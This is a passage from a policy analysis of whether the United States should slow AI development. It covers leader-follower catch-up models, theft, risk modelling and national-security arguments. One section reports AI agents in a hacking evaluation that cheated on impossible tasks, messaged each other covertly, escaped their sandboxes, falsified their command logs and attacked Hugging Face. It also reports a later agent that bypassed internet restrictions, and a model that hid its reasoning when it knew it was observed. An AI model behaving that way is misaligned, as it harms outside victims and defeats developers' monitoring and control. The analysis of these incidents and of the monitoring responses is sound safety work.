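A country that wants to slow down can first try to lengthen the time its rival needs to catch up. It can slow the rival's research (lower a) or make its own work harder to copy (lower δ). Gan treats hardware restrictions as a way to lower a, and better protection of algorithms as a way to lower δ.

For small changes, each 1% cut in the follower's own research lengthens the catch-up time by about 1% of the lead, and each 1% cut in diffusion lengthens it by about 1% of the difference between the catch-up time and the lead. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, that difference is also six months, so a 10% cut in either research or diffusion adds about 0.6 months.

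The better policy therefore depends on how much the follower relies on the leader. If the lead were eight months and the catch-up time still 12 months, cutting the follower's own research would add twice as much time as an equal cut in diffusion. With a four-month lead, the cut in diffusion would add twice as much.

In the full model Gan compares larger changes, starting from a catch-up time of 12 months:

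- Halving the diffusion rate adds 2.9 months.
- Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months.
- Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months.

The three changes in this list are not equally severe, so the list does not show that protecting secrets works better than restricting chips. Halving the growth of research capacity only slows what the follower adds to its current capacity, so it has little effect within a year. In the simple example, where speeds are constant, halving the follower's own research speed and halving diffusion each add about 4.4 months. Gan does not model what any of these policies would cost or whether a government could carry them out.

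None of these changes is enough by itself to give the United States an extra year or two. Even with diffusion halved, it could halt for at most about 15 months and keep its lead.

### Limits on inputs and delays in release

ChinaTalk examines how Chinese companies would respond to two kinds of American slowdown. It concludes that limits on compute or on automated AI research would reduce the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it, while longer delays before release would probably not reduce it and might widen it.

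Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the last one's compute, so giving up a large share of compute sets a developer back less than one might expect. At the rate implied by the Institute for Progress estimate, American companies that gave up half their research compute would lose about three and a quarter months, or roughly half of a six-to-seven-month lead. If they gave up three quarters, they would lose six and a half months, or about the whole lead.

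That calculation leaves out the slowdown in China that would follow. Gan's equations include it and give a milder result. Halving research compute would reduce the American speed by 29%, and the lead would eventually settle at about 5.4 months instead of six. Using only a quarter of the compute would halve the speed and leave a lead of 4.5 months. By both methods, the United States could tolerate a moderate limit. Whether it could tolerate a severe one depends on how much China actually gains from following.

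ChinaTalk prefers to call this gain "drafting", of which distillation is only one form. The term comes from cycling, where a rider close behind the leader meets less wind and keeps pace with less effort.

ChinaTalk illustrates the effect of release delays with an example. Suppose that following the United States puts China about six months ahead of where it would otherwise be. If American companies hold back new models for six months longer, Chinese companies lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the balance between the two countries may hardly change.

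Gan's equation supports this, and with some assumptions it supports the stronger claim that the lead would grow. Suppose that the follower learns only from released models and that the leader releases each one d months later than before. The follower now learns from a model that is νd points less capable than the leader's best, so its speed is a + δ(G − νd). It keeps pace with the leader only when the gap is:

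G = (ν − a)/δ + νd

The gap without the delay was (ν − a)/δ. The delay adds νd points, which is d months of the leader's progress. In the long run, each month of release delay would add a month to the true lead, while the lead measured by released models would stay the same.

This is probably too optimistic, because much of what China learns does not come from released models. Research ideas spread in other ways, and spies can steal a model before its release. If half of the diffusion came through such channels, a month of delay would add only half a month to the lead. Delaying releases still seems to be the form of restraint that least threatens a country's lead, but it does not reduce the risks from internal models.

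Slower development also makes copying less rewarding. As AI Futures Project points out, American companies would have weaker models for China to distill and worse algorithms for it to steal. Governments could also delay releases, so that reduced diffusion recovered part of the lead lost through slower development.

### Theft, independent research and late delays

Gan's equations treat diffusion as a steady flow, so they describe theft poorly. Someone who steals the weights of the best American model closes the gap in a day. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight, and notes that frontier laboratories are not on track to secure themselves against a state. If that is right, the United States cannot rely on either the six-month lead or the 12-month catch-up time.

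Weak security also undermines racing, because a company that advances quickly without protecting its weights produces better models for others to steal. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing capabilities while improving security as fast as possible could leave the United States with a larger lead once AI surpasses human abilities. This argument holds only if companies use the time to improve security.

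A theft would also do less damage if the thief could not repeat it. In the simple example, a leader that lost its whole lead and then ran at full speed would regain half of it in about five months, because the follower's own research is much slower. A leader that had slowed down before the theft would first have to speed up again.

Another objection is that China may need American help less than these figures assume. If a follower six months behind keeps pace entirely through its own research, it catches up with a halted leader in six months. Gan finds that it would need only 4.4 months if it had as much compute as the leader.

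China could become more like this follower by pooling its compute, acquiring more chips or making discoveries of its own. Qian doubts that China's other supposed strengths could make much difference during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into useful compute. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. These facts make a sudden jump in Chinese research less likely, but they are weaker evidence about a slowdown that lasts several years, because China would have time to build more chips.

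The last difficulty is that a delay of the same length loses more progress as AI speeds up AI research. At full speed, the leader in Gan's model takes 18 months to cross the modelled period, but it covers the first half of the distance in about 15 months and the second half in only three. By the same formulas, the leader's progress equals about 6% of the total distance in the six months before the period starts and about 70% in the period's last six months, so a six-month delay loses far more capability at the end than at the beginning.

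Waiting periods delay development mostly at the end, as the earlier example of a 90-day wait showed. Gan simulates a similar rule that limits researchers to models from a fixed number of months earlier. The leader stays ahead throughout, but its catch-up time falls as low as 3.9 months, compared with a low of 9.9 months in a full-speed race. A limit on monthly risk, which also slows development late, reduces the catch-up time to 1.5 months. The speed limit that Amodei proposed in November is a waiting period, so most of the reduction in the lead would probably come when the lead mattered most.

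Slowing down early instead would sacrifice less capability for each month of delay, but AI Futures Project considers a month of delay more valuable later, when the risks are greater and researchers can use more capable AI to study them. Its members' median forecasts for when AI will fully automate software engineering, which is roughly where Gan's model starts, ranged from 2027 to 2030. They disagreed about whether to slow down aggressively before that point. Slowing early would normally leave a smaller lead for later, although it could preserve more of the lead if security is poor now and improves later.

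## The slowdown as a safety measure

The safety argument for a unilateral slowdown has three premises:

1. Faster development makes loss of control more likely. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can stop or correct them.
2. Developers can turn extra time into safer models.
3. The risk that a country removes at home does not return from a rival that keeps going.

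A person can accept the first two and still oppose a unilateral slowdown, because a catastrophe that began in a Chinese laboratory could harm Americans too.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Supporters of a slowdown point mainly to an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an AI agent (a model that carries out a job over many steps) must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Each was supposed to work in its own sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) with no internet access and no contact with the others.

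Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave each other messages in Artifactory, the internal service from which they installed software, and they exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

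METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Earlier accounts had suggested one or two attackers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

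The agents divided up the work. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and some ran experiments that could spoil their own results but gave the others information. They also developed a way to falsify the record of their commands. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags. Their reasoning logs show that they expected the automated scorer to reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

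On 11 July, agents used previously unknown flaws to run code on Hugging Face's servers, and a day later they had administrator access to several groups of its machines. They then targeted OpenAI's network. OpenAI's security team noticed on 19 July, 11 days after the agents regained internet access.

The transcripts were so long that METR's investigators used AI agents to read much of them, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. The data was also missing some communication from the agents under investigation, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report. These problems affect the details of how the agents under investigation reasoned more than the basic facts about the attack, which OpenAI's own account confirms.

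### Carelessness or speed

The incident shows that AI agents can escape a developer's controls and attack outsiders without being told to. It's less clear that fast development was the cause, because OpenAI had left off protections it already used elsewhere. In later tests, running the model with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software cut its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works, but had not applied them to these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the investigation.

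People missed warnings too. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what was happening. A company developing models at half the speed could have made the same mistakes.

Speed matters more for future attacks. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack. If capabilities grow faster than developers can correct such behaviour, the same failures do more damage. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the alignment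 researcher Paul Christiano considers an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months. In thezvi's own view, humanity could lose control during 2027, but this is unlikely. These forecasters are informed, but the July attack only partly supports their forecasts, because it shows how agents can misbehave but not how soon they will be able to do serious harm.

There is more direct evidence that competition shortens safety work. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* describes tests of OpenAI's Astra model. Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. In 2025, the company had changed its safety rules to let it relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk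 system without them. A slowdown that bound every American company would weaken this pressure, though competition with China would remain.

### The pauses after the attack

OpenAI's response gives some evidence about what a developer can do with extra time. Immediately after the incident, it stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, and checked each one before restarting it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while researchers did smaller runs to see how the models behaved.

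OpenAI used the time to isolate its sandboxes better, probe its own systems for weaknesses by attacking them, and extend its monitoring. The new monitors are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Staff must then stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models under observation. It depends partly on the chain of thought, which does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. Pachocki told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in the chain of thought.

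The new controls failed in one respect within weeks. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no access to the live internet found a gap in the system that translates website names into addresses and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the dates of the pause as 20 September to 1 October.

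The response took hours in September, compared with 11 days in July, and the agent did far less harm. Two incidents aren't enough to tell how much of the improvement came from the August pause, since OpenAI also moved staff and spent more on monitoring. But they suggest that a few weeks of concentrated work can noticeably improve containment, which means keeping a model inside its sandbox. It is less clear whether the models became better aligned, because the September agent was still looking for ways around its restrictions.

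Anthropic also paused some training. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported that in August Anthropic argued its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Two weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

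### What an extra year or two could achieve

Whether an extra year or two would reduce the risk as much as Amodei expects depends on how developers use it. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur describes how his company is using its six weeks. It has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and begun to replace software from outside suppliers with its own. On alignment, it is improving its training data and the tasks it uses for reinforcement learning. Before adopting a new algorithm, it also checks whether the algorithm would make models harder to monitor.

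OpenAI has a similar list for alignment. It is training models to report a broken task instead of trying increasingly risky ways to complete it, to distrust instructions from other agents, and to stay within their original permissions during long jobs. Each item corresponds to something that went wrong in July, so a year of such work would plausibly prevent many repeats.

A slowdown would leave researchers with weaker AI assistants and weaker models to study at any given date. Access to stronger models matters because a failure is easier to fix once someone has seen it. Amodei himself compared aligning the models of 2023 to studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. If researchers could learn so little about today's models from those, they may also learn little about much stronger models from today's. This objection is stronger against a long pause than against pacing, under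 which developers keep producing stronger models but researchers have more time to study each one. It also helps explain why the AI Futures Project values a month of delay more highly when capabilities are greater.

The group doubts that a year or two would be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, because researchers are not close to knowing with high confidence how to align AI much more capable than humans. The American lead is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary.

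Amodei's second essay says that "with the right choices" developers can make the risks very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this. thezvi grants that good safeguards solve most of the practical problems with current systems. They disagree about whether that will stay true for much more capable systems, and nobody has the evidence to settle it.

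Fist and Khan suggest that governments and companies could prepare for automated AI research instead of relying on time alone. With the right preparation, they argue, its risks might be manageable even if capabilities advance faster than they do today. If so, the amount of safety work matters more than the length of the delay.

### Six weeks at one company

Anthropic's six-week delay to one training run shows how little one company can postpone dangerous capabilities by slowing down. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the delay and found that it postpones those capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about ten hours for every week of delay. The effect is small because dangerous capabilities could also come from a competitor or from Anthropic's smaller-scale research, which continued.

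Anthropic's 14-day waiting period has drawn even harsher criticism. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei was proposing to slow from 90 km/h to 50, and now thinks 85 is closer. Häggström supposes that there are six generations of Anthropic's models between the start of recursive self-improvement and the decisive level of capability, so the waits would add up to 84 days. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the real delay would be only half that.

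Outsiders can't check the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that the company's products kept coming out on schedule. The author still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic's share prospectus disclosed one of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

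The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, made a broader attack. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, it published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers accuse the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signers include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The center reported more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November in its newsletter.

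In his essay of 30 November, Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy as a way to show that responsible practices are possible, so that competitors copy them. He denies that the company is rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says the strategy works best for a company at the front, but admits that being there also speeds up the field. thezvi thinks this is a bad trade-off if even Anthropic's standards are inadequate, since competitors would then copy both those standards and the racing.

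Roger Dearnaley defended the delay in a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). He replied that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which is a sacrifice in itself. This is a good reply to someone who judges the company only by the two or three days, but it doesn't answer the Center for AI Safety's main charge, because a company can invest heavily in safety and still be racing. The statement's signers range from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, so we can infer little about slowing down from its broad support.

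A national slowdown would stop other American companies from simply carrying on, but it would leave the same problem abroad.

### How Gan models the danger from two countries

Gan has calculated how the total risk changes when the United States slows down and a follower does not. He extends the leader-follower model from the last section to include the risk of a loss of control or another catastrophic AI failure, which can start in either country. As before, the leader needs 18 months to get through the modelled period at full speed.

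The chance of catastrophe per month, given that none has happened yet, is the hazard λ (lambda):

λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

- h is the danger of having models of the current capability in use. It accumulates for as long as a country stays at that level.
- k × v is the danger of moving to stronger models whose properties nobody knows yet. Here v is the speed of progress and k is the danger per unit of capability gained.
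- S is the stock of safety knowledge. Every addition to it reduces both dangers from then on.

Both h and k grow with capability. H is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.39 for the leader alone, which gives a 75% probability of catastrophe.

In this equation, a slowdown lowers risk because developers reach each level with more safety knowledge, but raises it because they spend longer there. A year of safety research at the usual 5% of the leader's compute adds 1.03 to S, which multiplies all later hazards by about 0.36. The follower gains safety knowledge half as fast.

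Gan then compares several rules for the leader. A risk ceiling slows development whenever the monthly hazard would exceed a limit, and moves the freed compute to safety research. The research lag, described in the last section, limits researchers to older models. Without a follower, the ceiling reduces the leader's risk from 75% to 65%, and the lag reduces it to 68%. But when a follower is racing, both rules make the world less safe.

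| Rule for the leader | Global probability of catastrophe | Starting with the leader | Starting with the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% |
| Research lag | 87% | 51% | 36% |
| 12-month pause, freed compute to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% |
| No slowdown, 25% of compute for safety | 57% | 41% | 16% |
| Fixed shares: 5% for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% |
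| 12-month pause, freed compute to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% |

(Rounding explains why some rows do not add up exactly.)

### Why the timing of a slowdown matters

Gan assigns three quarters of the leader's risk to the second half of the distance, which the leader covers in the last three of the 18 months at full speed. The average hazard per month is therefore about 15 times as high in those three months as in the first 15.

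A risk ceiling barely slows the leader until the hazard is high, so it holds the leader back during the most dangerous stretch. The follower keeps advancing and catches up there, with less safety knowledge. If both race at full speed, the follower has covered only about a third of the distance when the leader finishes, according to a rough calculation from Gan's equations. The research lag has a similar effect to the ceiling because it also delays development mostly at the end.

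The 12-month pause comes at the start, when a month of delay carries little danger. Moving the freed compute to safety research raises safety's share of compute from 5% to 55%, which makes that research about 2.2 times as fast in Gan's formula. By the end of the year, this cuts the leader's later hazards to about 11% of what they would have been. If the freed compute goes to customers instead, the pause cuts them only to about 60%.

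The early pause has a serious drawback, because the follower catches up just as the pause ends and the leader has no time to respond if something goes wrong. Fixing research and safety shares for the whole period gives a higher global probability, 41%, but the follower always remains at least four and a half months from catching up. A government unsure of its lead might reasonably prefer fixed shares.

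More delay isn't always better. If the leader keeps 25% of its compute for safety but cuts capability research to 0.85%, its own contribution to the danger falls to 4%, but the follower's rises to 64% because the leader takes so long to finish.

The table also supports Dearnaley's defence of Anthropic. Raising the safety share to 25% by cutting the customer share lowers the global probability from 80% to 57% without slowing development. Slowing development by cutting the research share to 2.5%, with safety left at 5%, gives the same 57%. In this model, a slowdown helps most when developers also do much more safety research, so a law that only delayed new AI models would miss much of the benefit.

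### The lag and the proposed speed limit

Amodei's proposed speed limit of 60 to 90 days works like Gan's research lag, because a 90-day wait keeps researchers at least three months behind the best model. By a rough calculation from Gan's equations, a constant three-month lag would stretch the whole period from 18 months to about 21.5. The first half would take about two months longer, and the short, dangerous second half would grow from three months to about 4.5.

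So the speed limit would add delay at the point where Gan finds it harmful. The effect could still be much smaller than his 87% figure, which comes from simulating one specific lag, not Amodei's proposal. The danger would grow if regulators used their power to extend the delay.

Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts alignment, security and safety work, so safety researchers get the best model first. A law with the same exemption would give them a head start of two or three months with each new model. Gan's calibration gives this head start no value because it assumes that stronger models do not speed up safety research. If they do, the speed limit is better than the lag in the table. The exemption would need supervision, though, because Anthropic currently decides for itself which work counts as safety.

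### Assumptions behind the numbers

Gan presents the results as a scenario, not an estimate of the real risk. The 75% and the value of time both come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The group judged that independent risk assessments and government limits would reduce the 75% to 40%. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research to match. Because the model assumes that a year of work makes AI safer, it can't be evidence for that claim, but people who already accept it can use the model to compare rules.

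The speed of progress matters too. If the leader needs 36 months instead of 18, the best unilateral pause starts almost 15 months into the period rather than immediately, and leaves a global probability of 49%, compared with 87% in a race.

The most important assumption in Gan's main results is that the danger from both countries ends when the leader finishes, for example because the winner uses its AI to prevent a catastrophe elsewhere. He does not explain how it would do this. If the follower instead continues until it finishes too, the risk is 94% rather than 29% under the 12-month pause, 86% rather than 41% under the rule with fixed shares, and 99% in a full-speed race. The ceiling and the lag are then no longer much worse than racing, but only because almost every policy fails.

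Those figures are much better if the follower becomes more careful. Where the follower's danger continues, the figure for the 12-month pause is 62% if the follower's own safety research is as productive as the leader's at full speed, and 47% if the follower keeps its weaker programme but adopts half of the leader's safety progress. An American slowdown would therefore protect people better if American companies published their safety research and Chinese companies used it.

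## The slowdown as a national-security risk

Two days after Amodei called for slower AI development, President Trump replied on social media, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" According to Zee News' *Trump vs. Silicon Valley*, he also wrote that the United States was leading every other country "by a lot" and warned, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!"

Many American officials share the argument behind the slogan. They hold that the most capable AI gives a country military and economic power, and that a country that falls behind, even briefly, suffers lasting harm. Because they believe China will not slow down, they conclude that any American delay that uses up part of the lead makes the United States less secure.

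### Who makes the argument

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance fears that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (both quoted in Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026).

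In June, David Sacks warned against overregulation, saying that every month of the lead counts (Moriarty, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, 2026). In September, however, he told the AI companies to slow down if they wanted to, since they did not need Washington's permission (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026). Sacks may object only to a slowdown that the government imposes, and he may expect competitors to overtake any company that slows down alone. But if every month counts for national security, a voluntary slowdown by the whole industry would do as much harm as a compulsory one.

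The most detailed version of this argument comes from Anthropic, which now wants to slow down. Its paper *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two possible futures. In the first, the United States has tightened its export controls and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so a capability that American laboratories release in 2028 reaches China in 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington has not acted. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts them to use faster in its economy and armed forces. Its hackers have gained more access to American infrastructure, and its cheap models are spreading through the developing world.

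Unlike Trump, Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won, and it wants a large lead partly for safety. It argues that in a close contest, companies would rush out their models and governments would hesitate to regulate them. But the lead in its paper's bad scenario is about as large as the one the United States has today. By the paper's reasoning, the country was already in a dangerous position in May, and four months later Amodei asked it to slow down. He also asked for a lead "as large as possible", and the two requests are compatible only if other measures widen the lead by more than the slowdown shrinks it.

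### From a better model to usable power

A better AI model affects national security only once someone uses it, and some uses take longer to put into practice than others. Anthropic expects a government to field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". That is most plausible for hacking, which requires no new factories. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the flaws.

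A few months can matter. Suppose defenders need four months to repair the flaws that a new model can find. With a six-month lead, they finish two months before China has a similar model. With a three-month lead, China can exploit the remaining flaws for a month.

AI's capabilities are limited even in hacking. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that even a very intelligent AI has no reliable way into a computer not connected to any network. He adds that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, although Russia had strong reason to try in Ukraine.

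Turning a better model into military power takes many more steps when the weapons are physical. Amodei warns that a China with better AI could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What*, replies that a drone also requires minerals, components, energy, factories, trained engineers and a way to move it to the battlefield. A country can lead in models while trailing in all of these. He wants anyone who warns of a Chinese lead to specify what China could then do to the United States, whether the United States could counter it, and how long the advantage would last.

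Bauschard's objection weakens the claim that a model lead is decisive, but it does not show that the United States can safely lose that lead. NDTV reports that China increasingly dominates drone manufacturing and controls rare earths needed for precision-guided missiles. An American official could reply that a country with fewer factories needs better software to compensate. It is uncertain how far software can do so. In Ukraine, both sides answered each new drone with jamming or netting, and Weisiger expects an army with very advanced AI to face the same problem. It would lose equipment constantly, so the speed of its factories would limit what its AI could achieve.

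Armed forces also have to adopt the models. In November 2025, *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* found that the United States had little ability to use its strongest models for defence, because it lacked suitable computing infrastructure and bought technology too slowly. China's AI companies, by contrast, already worked closely with its army. In January 2026, Hegseth tried to speed up US adoption with a new strategy. An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* warns that a three-month lead in models can disappear if the other side is better at using them. If so, the Pentagon could offset some of the military disadvantage of a slowdown by adopting existing models faster.

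The economic side of the argument is weaker. Arbel and Tokson note that customers switch easily between AI models and often care more about price than capability, so a brief lead does little to help a company keep them. Leavy thinks a country can also win by supplying the open-weight models that everyone else builds on. He points to Qwen, a Chinese family of models downloaded three billion times in six months. But China achieved this without leading at the frontier. Pacing would hurt the United States in that contest mainly if its rules stopped American companies from publishing open models, as Leavy fears.

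### Whether a few months can be decisive

Both sides of the debate agree that it is better to be ahead, but they disagree about whether a country that falls behind can recover. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. If a lead of a few months could give China such an advantage, falling behind once would permanently defeat the United States. Otherwise, the United States could suffer for a while and then catch up.

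In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a decisive lead. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he compares the military advantage from superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to that from nuclear weapons. In another passage, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" once AI rapidly improves itself, because one side might have AI at roughly human level while the other's was far beyond it.

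A participant in a LessWrong discussion, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, responds to the usual reply that secrets leak by arguing that they leak at human speed. If AI made technological progress a hundred times as fast, a six-month lead would be worth 50 years of ordinary progress. Spies and researchers who change jobs would not work a hundred times as fast to make up for it.

Arbel and Tokson doubt that progress will accelerate this much, because returns to research usually diminish and they expect chips, factories and electricity to limit even self-improving AI. They also think that leaders help followers. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, competitors learned that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. *Mutually Assured Deregulation (2025)* likewise argues that America's far greater resources have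 not produced a durable gap in capability.

Individual advances leak within months, but American companies keep making new ones, so a lead can last for years. In Epoch AI's data, China never caught up. This lead has not, however, given the United States anything like control over China.

A decisive advantage may require a much larger lead in AI than advocates of racing seem to assume. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes AI progress as a series of numbered levels. Advocates seem to assume that at some level, AI can defeat any rival one level lower, but it might take AI at level 30 to defeat a rival at level 15. A country would then have to pull very far ahead while its rival tried to stop it by stealing models or sabotaging data centres. It would also have to keep control of its own AI, which becomes harder the faster it moves.

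Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. Some analysts worry that AI could locate a rival's submarines and mobile missiles or build a near-perfect missile defence. But two guests of the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez pointed out that nobody can rehearse a first strike against the real target. The strike would also have to be almost completely successful, because destroying 95% of an arsenal of 400 warheads would leave 20, enough to destroy many cities. A government would need extraordinary trust in its AI to take that risk.

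Much of this disagreement is about what AI will become. Kritik Bakis' essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* contrasts superintelligence with AI that remains uneven and eventually reaches limits. Even a narrow lead could be decisive if superintelligence arrives, while spreading AI through the economy matters more if progress is limited. Researchers cannot yet settle which is coming, so the security argument against slowing down is strongest for people who expect AI to become extremely powerful soon, many of whom are also the most worried about losing control of it.

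A lasting advantage could also arise without superintelligence. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, which summarises a RAND report by the same author, explains when an early lead becomes permanent economic dominance. The report models a leader and a follower that compete in AI capability, economic use and computing infrastructure. Self-improving AI is only one of several ways the leader can pull away, and a follower that catches up in models can still trail in the other two areas. This is mildly reassuring about pacing, which mainly reduces the lead in models.

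Falling behind China for a short period could still do lasting harm, even if it didn't give China a decisive advantage. Chinese hackers who break into a power company's network during a three-month lead may leave hidden access that remains after the United States catches up. This is a good reason to avoid falling behind, but not to treat every lost month as a step towards Chinese domination.

### If China keeps going

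The claim that China will not slow down can mean that it would reject an agreement, as Sacks expects, or that it would keep its present pace whatever the United States did. The second is less likely even if the first is true, because a US slowdown would leave Chinese developers with less American work to learn from.

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The table shows one country's payoffs, first as supporters of racing see them and then with the philosophers' corrections. The numbers only rank the outcomes.

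| The country's choice | Racing view: rival holds back | Racing view: rival races | Corrected: rival holds back | Corrected: rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The revised payoff for a race between the two countries is 1 instead of 2, because a race makes catastrophes more likely. The payoff for racing alone is 3 instead of 4, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. With these payoffs, a country no longer does better by racing than by holding back if its rival holds back.

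But with the corrected numbers, racing is still the better choice for a government that is unsure what its rival will do. It does as well as holding back if China holds back, and better if China races. The philosophers' case therefore depends on the further claim that a country's choice influences its rival's. If the United States races, Chinese leaders may conclude that they must race as well, and there was little evidence in 2025 that they had already begun. The philosophers take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, though they mention that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory. If that made a race between the two countries worth less than 0, holding back would be better even against a rival that raced.

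The table also leaves out pacing, so it presents a country that is ahead with a starker choice than it really has.

### How far ahead is far enough

Even someone who accepts the whole argument can still accept some delay. Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to make AI safe. On that view, a lead is useful partly because it allows a later delay, and a government has to decide when its lead is large enough.

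Qian got no clear answer in Washington and concluded that the implicit policy is "the larger, the better". People there told her that stricter export controls and action against distillation would make them more comfortable with pacing. She warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against any regulation of the pace of AI development.

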